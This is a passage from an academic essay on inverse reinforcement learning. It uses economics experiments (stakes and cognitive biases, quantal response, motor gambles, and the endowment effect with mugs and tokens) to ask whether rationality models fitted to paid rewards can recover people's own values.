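An IRL method must attribute the $5 either to what the person wants or to how they choose. It can put the distortion in the reward function, so that a 10 per cent chance of $25 really is worth $5 to them. Or it can set the reward equal to the money and put the distortion in the rationality model, as a tendency to treat 10 per cent as 20 per cent. The person then chooses as if the ticket were worth 0.2 × $25 = $5, although it is worth only 0.1 × $25 = $2.50 to them. Both accounts predict that the person will buy the ticket at any price below $5 and refuse it at any price above, so watching them buy more of these tickets will not show which is right. This is the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

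The accounts lead to different actions when a machine shops for this person. If the ticket costs $4, a machine that has put the distortion in the reward function will buy it. If the person enjoys long shots, the ticket is worth $1 more to them than it cost. If they misjudged the gamble, they lose $1.50 on average, or about $550 a year if the machine buys a ticket every day.

A machine whose rationality model includes the distortion will refuse to buy the ticket. This saves the person $1.50 if wanting the ticket was a mistake, but deprives them of something they value if it was not. Complaining may not help, because the machine can treat each new request for a ticket as another example of the error.

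The riskless copy can be used to divide the $5 between the two. Suppose the same person values the copy at $4, which is $1.50 too much. If they make the same error with the lottery, it is worth $5 − $1.50 = $3.50 to them, and the machine should buy the ticket at $3 but not at $4. Oprea's critics made a similar subtraction with his data, and Oprea notes that it left little of the original pattern to attribute to taste. But he has reservations about the method because lotteries may be harder to value than their copies, in which case the subtraction removes too little error.

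It can also remove too much. If the person said $4 because they thought the copy was a lottery, some of the $1.50 may be a real liking for long shots, which the machine will have treated as a mistake. An engineer who uses riskless copies this way therefore needs to check what each person thinks the copy pays, as Bernheim and colleagues did with their tables. Even that check doesn't catch every error, since about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

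When the evidence is unclear, what the machine should do depends on which error is worse. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly dismissing a sound choice is worse than missing a mistake, especially if the aim is to overrule people. On that view, the machine should buy the ticket at $4 unless it has good evidence of a mistake. Oprea's conclusion about welfare points towards refusing to buy it.

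The machine could instead tell the person that the ticket pays $2.50 on average and ask again. But Oprea cites several studies in which this kind of information hardly changed how people valued lotteries. Someone who still says $5 may like long shots, or the average may not help them much in deciding what the gamble is worth to them.

Enke and Graeber propose a third interpretation, that such answers reflect imperfect information, not mistakes or unusual tastes. The person may not know exactly what the ticket is worth to them, and $5 may be their best rough estimate. On this view, an observer should infer a range of possible values from the answer, which may well include values above and below $4.

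## Whether errors stay the same when payoffs grow or the task changes form

Someone who misjudges a $25 lottery ticket might be more careful with a $2,500 one. They might also judge the same odds differently if they had to win the prize by hitting a target. Either change would be a problem for a researcher who fits a rationality model in one paid task and reuses it in another, since the model's parameters have to stay the same. Experimenters can test whether they do by varying the payment size or the form of the task while still knowing the reward.

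### A month's income for a right answer

Economists outside the laboratory often suspect that people would stop making well-known mistakes if enough money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee. They then answered two questions of a different kind and could earn a bonus if one of these answers, chosen at random, was right. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for roughly half the students and 13,000 shillings ($130) for the rest. The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings.

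The questions tested four biases:

- **Neglect of base rates.** One per cent of women screened have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. What is the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer? It is about 8 per cent, but most people give a much higher figure. A second version used counts of women and a diagram.
- **Failure to think through cases.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend says that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Which cards would show whether this is true? The answer is 8 and brown, but many people choose green. A second version asked which drinkers in a bar to check for being under age.
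- **Reliance on intuition.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but 10 comes to mind first.
- **Anchoring.** Students produced an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth, then said whether some quantity was above or below it, such as the minutes light takes to reach Jupiter. Their estimates of the quantity tended to stay close to the arbitrary number.

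The larger bonus made students spend 39 per cent longer on each question, so they had noticed the money, but it did little to improve their answers. The last column of the table gives the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement.

| Question | Right at $1.30 | Change at $130 | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
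| Base rates, as probabilities | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, as counts | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Cards with drinkers and ages | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

Only the first change was statistically significant. The larger bonus didn't reduce anchoring either. Raising the arbitrary number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one.

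The results differed from what experts expected. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers, mostly experimental economists, to forecast them. On average, the researchers expected performance to improve by about a quarter when the small bonus replaced the flat fee, and by another quarter with the large bonus.

The flat fee and the small bonus produced almost identical response times and only slightly different error rates. Every student worked for the flat fee first, so practice could have affected this comparison. Still, the result is mildly reassuring about experiments such as the van game, where participants earned the same whatever they answered.

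### What a constant β would predict

Suppose people choose between a right and a wrong answer, and 30 per cent choose the wrong one when $1.30 is at stake. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of a right answer equal β times the money at stake, which here is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If β stays the same and $130 is worth a hundred times as much as $1.30, the log-odds rise to 85 and the chance of an error falls to about one in 10³⁷.

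The students faced more than two options, but the prediction is much the same. There are 16 ways to turn over some, all or none of four cards, and only one earns the bonus. If b is the average value of giving the right answer, the Boltzmann model gives

P(right) = exp(βb) / (exp(βb) + 15)

Each answer had a 50 per cent chance of counting for the bonus, so b was $0.65 or $65. With the numbers and colours, 19 per cent of students were right at the lower stake, which implies that β was about 1.9 per dollar. If β had stayed the same, almost everyone would have been right at the higher stake, but about 14 per cent were, which implies a β of 0.014 per dollar.

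An observer who didn't know the bonus and applied the first β to the second group would underestimate it by a factor of about 100. Based on the students' answers about numbers and colours, the observer would estimate the $130 bonus at 94 cents. Based on the bar version, with β fitted to that version, the estimate would be $1.35.

An observer can just as easily make the opposite error by knowing that $130 is at stake but keeping the low-stakes β. The model then rules out mistakes of that size, so every wrong answer looks deliberate, and the observer would have to conclude that the students wanted to turn over the green card.

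### Games with larger payoffs

Economists had found a similar problem in games. When two people play against each other, an action's payoff depends on what the other person does, so the Boltzmann model has to describe both players at once. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the Boltzmann model, given how often the other actually takes each action.

Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down while Ben chooses Left or Right. Ann earns 9 if they choose Up and Left, and 1 if they choose Down and Right. Ben earns 1 from either of the other two combinations. In the standard equilibrium, where nobody makes mistakes, Ann plays Up half the time and Ben plays Left a tenth of the time. If both players have a β of 1 per unit of payoff, Ann should play Up 89 per cent of the time and Ben should play Left 31 per cent of the time. Multiplying all the payoffs by four does not change the standard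 equilibrium, but should reduce these figures to 74 and 13 per cent, because both players make fewer errors.

McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested this kind of prediction in a set of two-by-two games and found little support for it. Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey had developed, had fitted earlier data from such games much better than the standard equilibrium did. So a model can describe behaviour well at one scale of payoff but predict it wrongly at another. The fit of quantal response equilibrium improved significantly when the researchers allowed players to differ from one another.

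### Why more money may not mean fewer errors

The second hundred dollars is surely worth less than the first, but this does little to explain the results in Nairobi. Even if $130 were worth only ten times as much as $1.30, an error rate of 30 per cent should fall to 0.02 per cent. The explanation would work only if a month's income were worth hardly more to a student than the price of a snack.

People may instead judge each payment relative to the others on offer. A model of this kind divides the difference in value by the range R between the best and worst payoffs:

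P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v₁ − v₂) / R))

Multiplying every payoff by 100 also multiplies R by 100, so the error rate stays the same. Some researchers assume something similar without making it their subject. For example, Wu and colleagues (2009) fitted a model to choices between lotteries in which the random error in judging a lottery grows in proportion to the lottery's value. The model also treats the value of money as a power of the amount, so multiplying all the prizes by the same factor has no effect on choice.

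If this is how people choose, an observer can't recover the size of a reward even with the right β, because behaviour depends only on relative sizes. The choice between two options will also depend on what else is available. For example, the walker can earn $7 by the straight route, $6 by the detour and nothing by standing still. If they choose the straight route 73 times for every 27 times they choose the detour, β is 7 in this model. Adding a third route that pays $70 should reduce that ratio to about 52 to 48, although the original routes still pay the same. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicts no change in the ratio, so an experimenter who sets the payments can tell the two models apart.

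People respond to the absolute amount in some ways, so relative judgement can't be the whole explanation. The students in Nairobi worked longer for the large bonus and did better on the bat-and-ball problem. In the ultimatum game in India, players rejected far fewer offers when the sum was a thousand times larger.

Enke and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that many of these errors come from not knowing how to approach the problem. Extra effort can get someone past the first answer that comes to mind, which is enough for the bat-and-ball problem because the intuitive answer is easy to check and reject. In the card problem, effort doesn't give them the idea of checking whether a brown card has an even number on the back. An extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Students were also confident, averaging 6.2 on a scale from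 0 to 7 for the card questions, and higher stakes hardly raised their confidence.

The result also counts against the view that these biases are a sensible way to save mental effort. According to one such model, people adjust their estimates further from an anchor when accuracy pays better, but the students did not.

Some of the errors that a rationality model treats as noise therefore don't depend on the reward. Suppose 70 per cent of people know the right answer and the other 30 per cent are sure of a wrong one. The error rate will be 30 per cent at any stake. A researcher who fits one β to the group will get a reasonable value at each stake, but that value will reflect the mix of people and the size of the payment, not how careful anyone is. Letting β vary between people would capture this only if nearly everyone's β were close to zero or very high.

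Enke and colleagues chose questions that people are known to get wrong, so their result is a poor guide to ordinary slips. Someone who picks the smaller of two clearly marked sums because they weren't looking would probably look if the sums were large. A model meant to work at several stakes therefore needs at least two kinds of error, one that shrinks as the payment grows and one that doesn't. Researchers can estimate the amount of each only by varying the payment.

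### Where to aim a finger

The two card questions have the same logical structure, and the students answered both for the same money. At the lower stake, 59 per cent answered the question about drinkers correctly, but only 19 per cent did so for the one about numbers and colours. In the Boltzmann model, β was about two and a half times as high for the drinkers question. A change of form can therefore matter more than a hundredfold change in pay, and it can be much larger than a change of wording.

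In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy gave people a risky choice in the form of a movement. Participants had to touch a screen quickly, earning a reward for landing inside a green circle and incurring a penalty for landing inside a red circle that partly overlapped it. Because fast pointing is imprecise, each participant's finger landed somewhat at random around the point they aimed at. Choosing where to aim therefore meant choosing a lottery over the possible outcomes.

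Strips make the problem easier to calculate than circles. Suppose a green strip is 18 mm wide, and a red one covers its left half and continues well beyond it. Touching green earns 1 cent, touching red costs 5 cents, and a touch in the overlap counts as both. If a person aims x mm from the left edge of the green strip, their average gain is

P(green | x) − 5 × P(red | x)

If their touches scatter around the aim point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mm, aiming at the centre of the green strip loses 1.5 cents on average, while aiming at the middle of its clear half earns 0.2 cents. The best aim is 16.4 mm, close to the strip's far edge, which earns 0.5 cents even though about a third of touches miss the strip. Someone with a steadier hand and a standard deviation of 2 mm should aim at 14.2 mm and will earn nearly a cent on average.

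The best place to aim depends on the payments and on the person's own accuracy. Trommershäuser and colleagues found that people aimed close to this point. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, found a similar result when the target's value fell steadily to zero over time, so people had to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. For 13 of 16 people, performance was indistinguishable from the best possible.

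"Indistinguishable" allows for some error. In the example with strips, aiming 1 mm to either side of the best point costs only about 5 per cent of the earnings, so a person can miss the best point noticeably and still earn nearly the maximum. Similarly, students could misprice the $2 card noticeably and still earn nearly the maximum.

People do worse in other movement tasks. *Decision making in slow and rapid reaching* notes that people tend to take good paths when they must start reaching before they know which target is correct, but rarely choose well between pursuing two goals at once and focusing on one. According to its subtitle, people sacrifice success to minimise effort. If so, the task lacked what Smith called dominance, and part of the apparent error is a preference for less effort.

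### Inferring a penalty from the aim

Researchers can also infer rewards from movements. Wolpert and Landy (2012) list inferring people's loss functions in motor tasks as one success of this approach. A loss function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

With the strips, the inference takes one line. If the penalty is r times the reward and the scatter has a standard deviation of σ, the best aim is very nearly

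x = 13.5 + σ² × ln(r) / 9

An observer who sees someone aim at 16.4 mm with a scatter of 4 mm can solve this for r and get the correct value, 5.

In a pointing task, an observer can measure the scatter of someone's touches on the screen without knowing what any touch is worth. This is an advantage over the choices in earlier examples, where an observer couldn't work out β without knowing the reward.

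But people aim according to the scatter they think they have. Suppose the person's scatter is 4 mm but they believe it is 3 mm. They will aim at 15.1 mm, and an observer who uses the measured scatter will conclude that the penalty is only 2.5 times the reward. A researcher who set the penalty at 5 cents will notice the error, but nobody would notice it if the penalty were the person's fear of knocking over a glass.

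### The same gamble in writing and as a target

People who aim nearly perfectly may still choose poorly between written lotteries. Comparing separate experiments can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways. *Movement planning under risk differs from decision making under risk* (Dal Martello, 2006) describes a study in which the same people did both tasks. At the end, they could play one of the written lotteries they had chosen and attempt one of the movements, and they received the outcomes. None of the eight participants maximised their average winnings with the written lotteries, but five made choices consistent with doing so when the lotteries took the form of movements.

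Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, made written gambles and a motor task mathematically equivalent. Participants first practised hitting a target so that the researchers could measure each person's accuracy. They then chose between targets that carried different prizes. For someone who would hit a target 80 per cent of the time, a $36 prize for hitting it is the same gamble as a written 80 per cent chance of $36.

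In a first experiment, people took more risks with the targets than with the written lotteries. A second experiment was designed to find out why. It used 120 pairs of lotteries, with prizes from $30 to $150 and chances from 20 to 96 per cent. For each person and each form, the researchers estimated how the value of a prize rises with its amount, how noisy the choices were, and how the person weighted probabilities. For the last of these they used the formula

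w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

where p is the real probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in the choice. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, the person gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, as prospect theory predicts. If γ is above 1, they do the opposite.

More than half of the trials used pairs of lotteries with the same average payoff. The table shows how a person who values money in proportion to its amount would value the lotteries in two such pairs, using illustrative γ values of 0.7 and 1.3.

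| Lottery | Real average | As weighted, γ = 0.7 | As weighted, γ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% chance of $30 | $28.80 | $27.00 | $29.50 |
| 80% chance of $36 | $28.80 | $25.40 | $31.20 |
| 24% chance of $30 | $7.20 | $8.30 | $6.10 |
| 20% chance of $36 | $7.20 | $8.90 | $5.60 |

When γ is 0.7, the person chooses the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, which is the common ratio effect again. When γ is 1.3, the person makes the opposite choice in both pairs.

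Wu and colleagues found the usual distortion in the written lotteries and the opposite distortion in the movements, and the difference was statistically significant. The value people placed on the prizes did not differ systematically between the two forms. This second finding is more encouraging for anyone who wants to infer rewards, because it suggests that people wanted the same things in both tasks and differed in how they pursued them.

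*Attraction effect in motor planning* (2015) argues against the idea that people generally make better choices when they use their hands. Their choices are still distorted if the distortion runs in the opposite direction, and a person can aim almost optimally while misjudging which of two targets to try for.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. A written lottery states its probability, but people have to judge their chance of hitting a target from practice. If they misjudge their own accuracy, the error could look like a distortion of probability. Suppose someone thinks their scatter is two-thirds of what it really is. A target they hit 80 per cent of the time will seem 95 per cent certain, and one they hit 96 per cent of the time will seem almost certain. The harder target with the $36 prize then looks clearly better, just as it does to someone with a γ of 1.3. This mistake hardly affects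 the choice between the two small targets, though, so it can explain only part of the pattern.

An experimenter can separate people's beliefs about their chances of hitting a target from distortions in how they weight those chances by offering the same reward for hitting either of two targets. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) used this method. The choice then depends only on which target the person thinks is easier to hit. Overweighting or underweighting the probabilities can't change the choice as long as the weights keep the probabilities in the same order.

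*Risk aversion in the adjustment of speed-accuracy tradeoff depending on time constraints* (2019) compared two equivalent conditions that required exactly the same movements. Delay reduced the gain in one condition and the probability of getting it in the other. People used different strategies in the two conditions, even though they would have misjudged their own skill equally in both. So a model of someone's errors may not carry over even from one movement task to another.

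Reusing such a model can give a worse estimate than using none. Suppose a prize is worth $40 to someone, and they have a 10 per cent chance of winning it by hitting a target. With a γ of 1.3, they treat the chance as about 5 per cent and will give up the attempt for a sure $2.08. An observer who ignores distortion divides $2.08 by 0.1 and concludes that the prize is worth about $21 to them. A second observer has measured the same person's errors on written lotteries and found a γ of 0.7. This observer corrects for it by dividing by 17 per cent instead of 10, which lowers the estimate to $12.50.

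## Tokens and mugs: the same market with paid values and with people's own

Pointing at a target and choosing between written lotteries are both paid tasks. An experimenter can test whether a model that works for paid rewards also works for things people want for themselves by using the same procedure for each. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) did this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, with encouragement from Vernon Smith. Their students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, then traded coffee mugs.

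The researchers wanted to explain why people often ask far more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Some economists blamed the procedure. Sellers might ask too much out of habit, the instructions might confuse people, or trading might be too much trouble. Any of these problems should also affect trade in tokens, so the token markets served as a control.

### Why half the mugs should change hands

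The first experiment took place in a class of 44 students at Cornell University. In each token market, half the students owned a token and the other half could buy one. Each student received a form showing what a token was worth to them, from $0.25 to $8.75, and a list of prices. They marked the prices at which they would trade. The experimenters then worked out the price at which supply met demand. After each market, they drew three buyers and three sellers at random and paid them what they had earned.

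After three token markets, the experimenters gave every second student a mug that cost $6 at the campus bookstore. The class then held four mug markets using the same kind of form. Next, the students without mugs received boxed pens, and the class held four pen markets. Only one market for each good counted, and nobody knew which until the end. Buyers paid with their own money.

Economic theory predicts how many mugs should change hands, even though nobody knew what a mug was worth to any of the students. Suppose four people value a mug at $8, $6, $4 and $2, and two of them, chosen at random, are given mugs. After trading, the two who value mugs most should have them. On average, one of those two will already have a mug, so one mug should be sold. By the same reasoning, 11 of the 22 mugs at Cornell should have changed hands. The prediction assumes that owning a mug doesn't change how much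 someone values it.

The table shows the results of the first four experiments. The students in the last two received no money for trading tokens.

| Students | Object | Trades predicted in each market | Actual trades, market by market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 |
| 44 | Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 |
| 44 | Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |
| 38 | Tokens | 10, 10, 8 | 10, 9, 7 |
| 38 | Mugs | 9.5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
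| 38 | Folding binoculars | 9.5 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| 26 | Tokens | 6.5 | 5 |
| 26 | Pens | 6.5 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 74 | Tokens | 18.5 | 15, 16 |
| 74 | Mugs | 18 or 18.5 | 6, 4, 4, 8, 8 |

Altogether, the students made 91 per cent of the predicted trades in tokens but only 31 per cent of those in other goods. In the first experiment, the median buying and selling prices for tokens were identical, and the three market prices of $3.75, $4.75 and $4.25 were exactly as predicted. For mugs, the median owner wanted $5.25, while the median non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. Pen owners also asked more than twice what the other students offered. The median buyer would pay $0.75 for the binoculars in every market, and the median seller wanted $1.25 in the first two and $1.75 in the last two.

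Counting trades is a fairly lenient test of whether people state their true values. A seller whose token is worth $2 can ask $3 and still sell it at a market price of $4.25. If token values are spread evenly from zero upwards, and sellers ask r times what buyers would offer for a token of the same value, the number of trades falls to 2/(1 + r) of the prediction. Trading at 91 per cent of the predicted volume is therefore compatible with sellers asking 20 per cent more than buyers would offer, but that gap is much too small to explain the mug prices.

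Students in these markets might have hoped to influence the price by exaggerating. Kahneman and colleagues removed this motive in a fifth experiment by drawing the price at random, a version of the method that Cason and Plott later tried with their $2 card. The 59 students made 29 of the 31 predicted trades over two unpaid token markets, but only 6 of the predicted 14.5 in mugs. The median owner wanted $5.75 for a mug, and the median non-owner would pay $2.25.

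Bargaining face to face gave a similar result. In each of 35 pairs of students, one student had a ticket worth $3 to them and $5 to their partner, and 29 pairs agreed on a sale. The pairs also bargained over chocolate bars that the partners had won in a game. Only 7 bars were sold, although 17.5 sales were expected.

### What the token model infers about mugs

A simple rationality model describes the token markets well. People agree to sell a token at any price above its value to them and to buy one at any price below it. An observer who saw only the completed forms could use this model to estimate the token values, then check the estimates against the values the experimenters had assigned.

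The same model implies that a mug was worth $5.25 to the typical owner at Cornell and less than half as much to the typical non-owner. But the students had received mugs according to where they sat. Two groups of 22 could differ a little in how much they like mugs, but chance can't explain why, in one experiment after another, owners asked for so much more than non-owners would pay.

The noise parameter β can't explain the gap between the two groups' prices. If students had marked their forms carelessly, both groups' prices would have moved towards the middle of the list rather than apart. So either receiving a mug more than doubles its value to a person, or the model that passed the token test is wrong about mugs.

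The tokens were worth only the cash paid for them, and Kahneman and colleagues did not expect people to become attached to them, or to goods that a shop buys to resell. The token markets could therefore detect a problem that affects everything people trade, but not one that arises only with things they want to keep.

### Do owners really value their mugs more?

Kahneman and colleagues attributed the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices for the mugs to loss aversion. They argued that sellers think of the mug as a loss while buyers think of it as a gain. They considered the gap a real feature of people's preferences and not a mistake that practice would remove. Richard Thaler had named it the endowment effect in 1980.

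Suppose gaining a mug is worth v to someone, and losing one feels λ times as bad as gaining one feels good. They would choose a mug over any sum below v, but would not sell one they owned for less than λv. To measure the two amounts separately, the researchers added a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and chose between a mug and money at each price. Choosers and sellers would both leave with either a mug or the money.

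Among 77 students, the median seller wanted $7.12, the median chooser preferred money to the mug once the amount reached $3.12, and the median buyer would pay $2.87. This makes v about $3.12 and λ about 2.3. In a second experiment with 117 students, in which the mugs still had their price tags, the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00. Choosers were as well off as sellers, so a difference in wealth can't explain why sellers wanted more than choosers. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from reluctance to give up the mug rather than reluctance to pay for one.

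Jack Knetsch had found the same reluctance without using prices, so a habit of haggling can't explain his result. He gave some students a mug and later offered to swap it for a chocolate bar, and he gave others the bar and later offered them a mug. *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) reports that 89 per cent of the first group kept the mug and 90 per cent of the second kept the chocolate. But when Plott and Zeiler changed parts of the procedure, such as how students received the goods and made their choices, the difference disappeared, even though students still owned what they had been given.

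If dislike of losses causes the gap, the people who dislike losses most should have the largest gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this in paid surveys of 4,000 American adults, using lotteries instead of mugs. People again asked for more as sellers than they offered as buyers, but the size of a person's gap had little relation to how that person treated losses in other gambles.

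The same surveys found that a person's buying and selling prices for a lottery were at best weakly correlated. The correlation would be strong if everyone's selling price were about 2.3 times their buying price, so an observer can't find what a person would pay by dividing their selling price by 2.3. The two prices may be more closely related for mugs, which are easier to value than lotteries.

### Do traders learn to stop?

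The reluctance to sell may instead be a bias. On this view, a mug is worth about $3 to both owners and choosers, and an owner who refuses $5 for it is making a mistake. The factor λ then belongs in the rationality model, not in the reward function.

The students at Cornell showed no sign of learning to avoid such a mistake over four markets. Earlier studies had reported that market experience greatly reduces the gap, but Kahneman and colleagues reexamined two of them and were not convinced. In one, which paid people to taste a bitter liquid, the median selling price was still 2.6 times the median buying price at the end. In the other, which concerned trees in a park, the ratio of average prices fell from 77 in a hypothetical survey to 6.1 in the first auction that could count, and then only slightly further, to 5.6, in the last.

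Dealers get much more practice than an hour in a classroom provides. In 2003 the economist John List published experiments in which people at a sports collectibles market could swap an item he gave them for another. Those with little trading experience tended to keep the item they were given, but Plott and Zeiler note that experienced traders did not. List later found similar results in a study that tested whether such learning carries over to unfamiliar situations.

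Experience may have corrected a mistake, but this result has other possible explanations. People who don't get attached to their possessions may be more likely to become traders. Or traders may come to see any object as something to resell, in which case Kahneman and colleagues would not expect a gap either. Experience would then have changed what the traders wanted, or how they thought of the object, without correcting an error.

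Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard proposed in 2010 that inexperienced people are wary of trading itself, whatever the goods. They made some participants trade in a series of practice exchanges and let others choose whether to. When everyone was later free to keep or swap a new item, those who had been forced to trade no longer favoured what they already had. If people keep their mugs because they are wary of trading, an observer would be wrong to infer that they love the mugs. The wariness may also persist, because people who avoid trading never find out that it would have gone well.

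### Did the participants misunderstand?

Even when the price is set at random, people may ask for more than a mug is worth to them because they are used to haggling. In *Experimental tests of the endowment effect*, Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues (1996) suspected that the words "buy" and "sell" encourage this. The team, which included Vernon Smith, repeated the experiment with sellers, choosers and buyers but described every decision as a choice between a mug and an amount of money.

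| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, average price | $6.89 | $3.05 | $1.91 |
| Neutral wording, average price | $5.36 | $3.88 | $2.19 |

The ratio of selling to buying prices fell from 3.6 to 2.4, which is still large. The two rows come from different universities, so the wording may not explain all of the change.

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) combined the precautions they had found in earlier studies. Participants answered anonymously, received detailed training in the pricing method and practised for real money on 14 lotteries before they priced a mug. The gap for mugs disappeared. Plott and Zeiler concluded that earlier gaps could be due to misconceptions about the procedure and were not good evidence that people value something more because they own it.

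The experiment changed many things at once, so it doesn't show which of them removed the gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment with the same title, pointed out that participants in the practice rounds kept asking more for lotteries as sellers than they offered as buyers. In their own version of the experiment, they also found no gap for mugs but a lasting one for lotteries. If the training had taught people to state their true values, it should have removed the gap for both.

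In *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory*, a reply written before the comment appeared in print, Plott and Zeiler (2010) objected that the lotteries were the training, so nobody had practised before pricing them. They also thought that people had different expectations as sellers and as buyers. If sellers expect to win and buyers expect to lose, the lotteries they are pricing seem different to them. In the data from Isoni and colleagues, 7 per cent of selling prices for the larger lotteries were at or above the top prize, compared with 4 per cent of buying prices, while 14 per cent of buying prices were at or below the lowest prize, compared with 2 per cent of selling prices.

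Isoni and colleagues suggested other reasons why the mug gap might have vanished. Participants had just received cash for turning up, which they may have spent more freely than their own money. Details such as the mug's position may also have made selling feel less like a loss. If so, the procedure weakened the endowment effect rather than clearing up a misunderstanding. Plott and Zeiler replied that nobody had properly tested the cash explanation. Such a test would add a payment for turning up to the original 1990 procedure and see whether the gap disappeared.

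The result may not be reliable. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate it and found that the mug gap remained. It remained even among people who made no clear mistakes in the practice rounds, meaning they never chose a price that could do worse than another but could not do better. Misunderstanding may widen the gap in some experiments, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

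### What is the mug worth?

Suppose a machine manages the belongings of the median seller in the experiment with choosers, and someone offers $5 for the mug. The three explanations lead to different estimates of what the mug is worth.

| Explanation of the gap | Value to an owner | Value to a non-owner | Sell for $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a mug makes people want it more | $7.12 | About $3 | No |
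| Owners are biased | About $3 | About $3 | Yes |
| People misunderstood the procedure | Probably between $2.87 and $7.12 | The same | Explain the procedure and ask again |

If owners are biased, selling the mug makes this person about $2 better off. If the mug is really worth $7.12 to them, selling it leaves them about $2 worse off. But once they no longer own a mug, they may value one at only $3 and be glad to have the $5. A machine built to assume that ownership changes people's values still needs a rule for whether to count their values before or after the sale.

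Kahneman and colleagues used the tokens to argue that misunderstanding did not explain their results, since people who misunderstand a form should get it wrong whatever they are trading. This is a good argument against confusion about the form, but a weaker one against a habit of haggling. With a token, as with Vossler and McKee's value cards, people don't have to work out what it is worth. With a mug they do, and they may fall back on asking high and offering low. Franciosi and colleagues made the related point that in a market where one person's answer can affect the price, people may see more reason to exaggerate when nobody knows what the goods are worth to everyone else.

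The token results can't be used to distinguish a bias from a real change in value either. Both explanations predict that people will price tokens correctly, because selling a token for more than its cash value isn't a loss of any kind.

### Similar results with tokens, different results with mugs

Procedures that worked equally well with tokens have produced different gaps for mugs, so success with paid values is not a good guide to what people do with their own. Franciosi and colleagues also ran markets in which 12 buyers and 12 sellers could see the best rejected offers on a screen and change their own offers until trading closed. In four of these sessions, participants first traded for cash over ten rounds, with new values each round. They made 225 of the 244 predicted trades, or 92 per cent, almost exactly the same share as in the 1990 token markets. They then traded mugs in the same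 way and made 16 of the 24 predicted trades, or 67 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the first four experiments of 1990.

Part of this difference may be because each buyer in these sessions received $9.99 to spend or keep, whereas buyers in 1990 had to use their own money. But Franciosi and colleagues found no relationship between how much people had earned in the earlier rounds and what they offered or asked for a mug.

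In the studies that trained people before they priced a mug, four of the practice "lotteries" always paid a fixed sum, such as 30 cents, so the right answer was known. Plott and Zeiler calculated that about 3 per cent of their participants' answers were wrong, compared with about 23 per cent in the experiment by Isoni and colleagues. Neither group showed a gap for mugs, but participants in the study by Fehr and colleagues who made no clear mistakes in practice did.

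These comparisons involve different people, countries and instructions, and a mistake over 30 cents costs almost nothing. A better test would check, within one experiment, whether people who handle known values well also have a smaller gap for mugs. Researchers at Bentley University have been collecting suitable data. For *Using Bayes Factor Functions to synthesize evidence from replications of experiments*, Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025) repeated the mug experiment in several classes of about 20 to 34 students. Each student priced a token in two unpaid rounds, with a new assigned value each time, and then bought or sold a real mug. Students used the same list of prices, from $0 to $12.50, for tokens and mugs.

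Kurt and colleagues combined five of these replications and found that a gap of about 0.61 standard deviations best fit the data for mugs. If prices follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of non-owners would pay less than the average owner asks. The researchers planned at least five more replications, each deliberately too small to be convincing alone, because they were mainly interested in how to combine weak evidence.

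Their plan compares only the mug prices, but they could also use the token rounds to separate students who priced both tokens correctly from those who didn't. If the gap were much smaller among the students who priced them correctly, misunderstanding would become a more plausible explanation. If it were the same size, the owners' high prices would more likely reflect a bias or a real attachment to the mug, but the token rounds could not show which.

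## From paid rewards to people's own values: the argument premise by premise

To trust IRL with people's own values because it has worked with paid rewards, an engineer needs an argument like this one:

1. The participants pursued the paid reward.
2. With a given rationality model, IRL recovered that reward from their behaviour.
3. The same rationality model links people's own values to their behaviour.
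4. People have own values of the form the method assumes, usually one fixed number for each state or action.

The conclusion is that IRL with this model recovers people's own values. Experimenters can check premises 1 and 2 because they set the reward, but they can't check premises 3 and 4 that way. Premise 3 also doesn't follow from the first two. The students at Cornell priced tokens accurately, yet the model that fitted their token prices gave a mug different values depending on who owned it.

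### What a failed test shows

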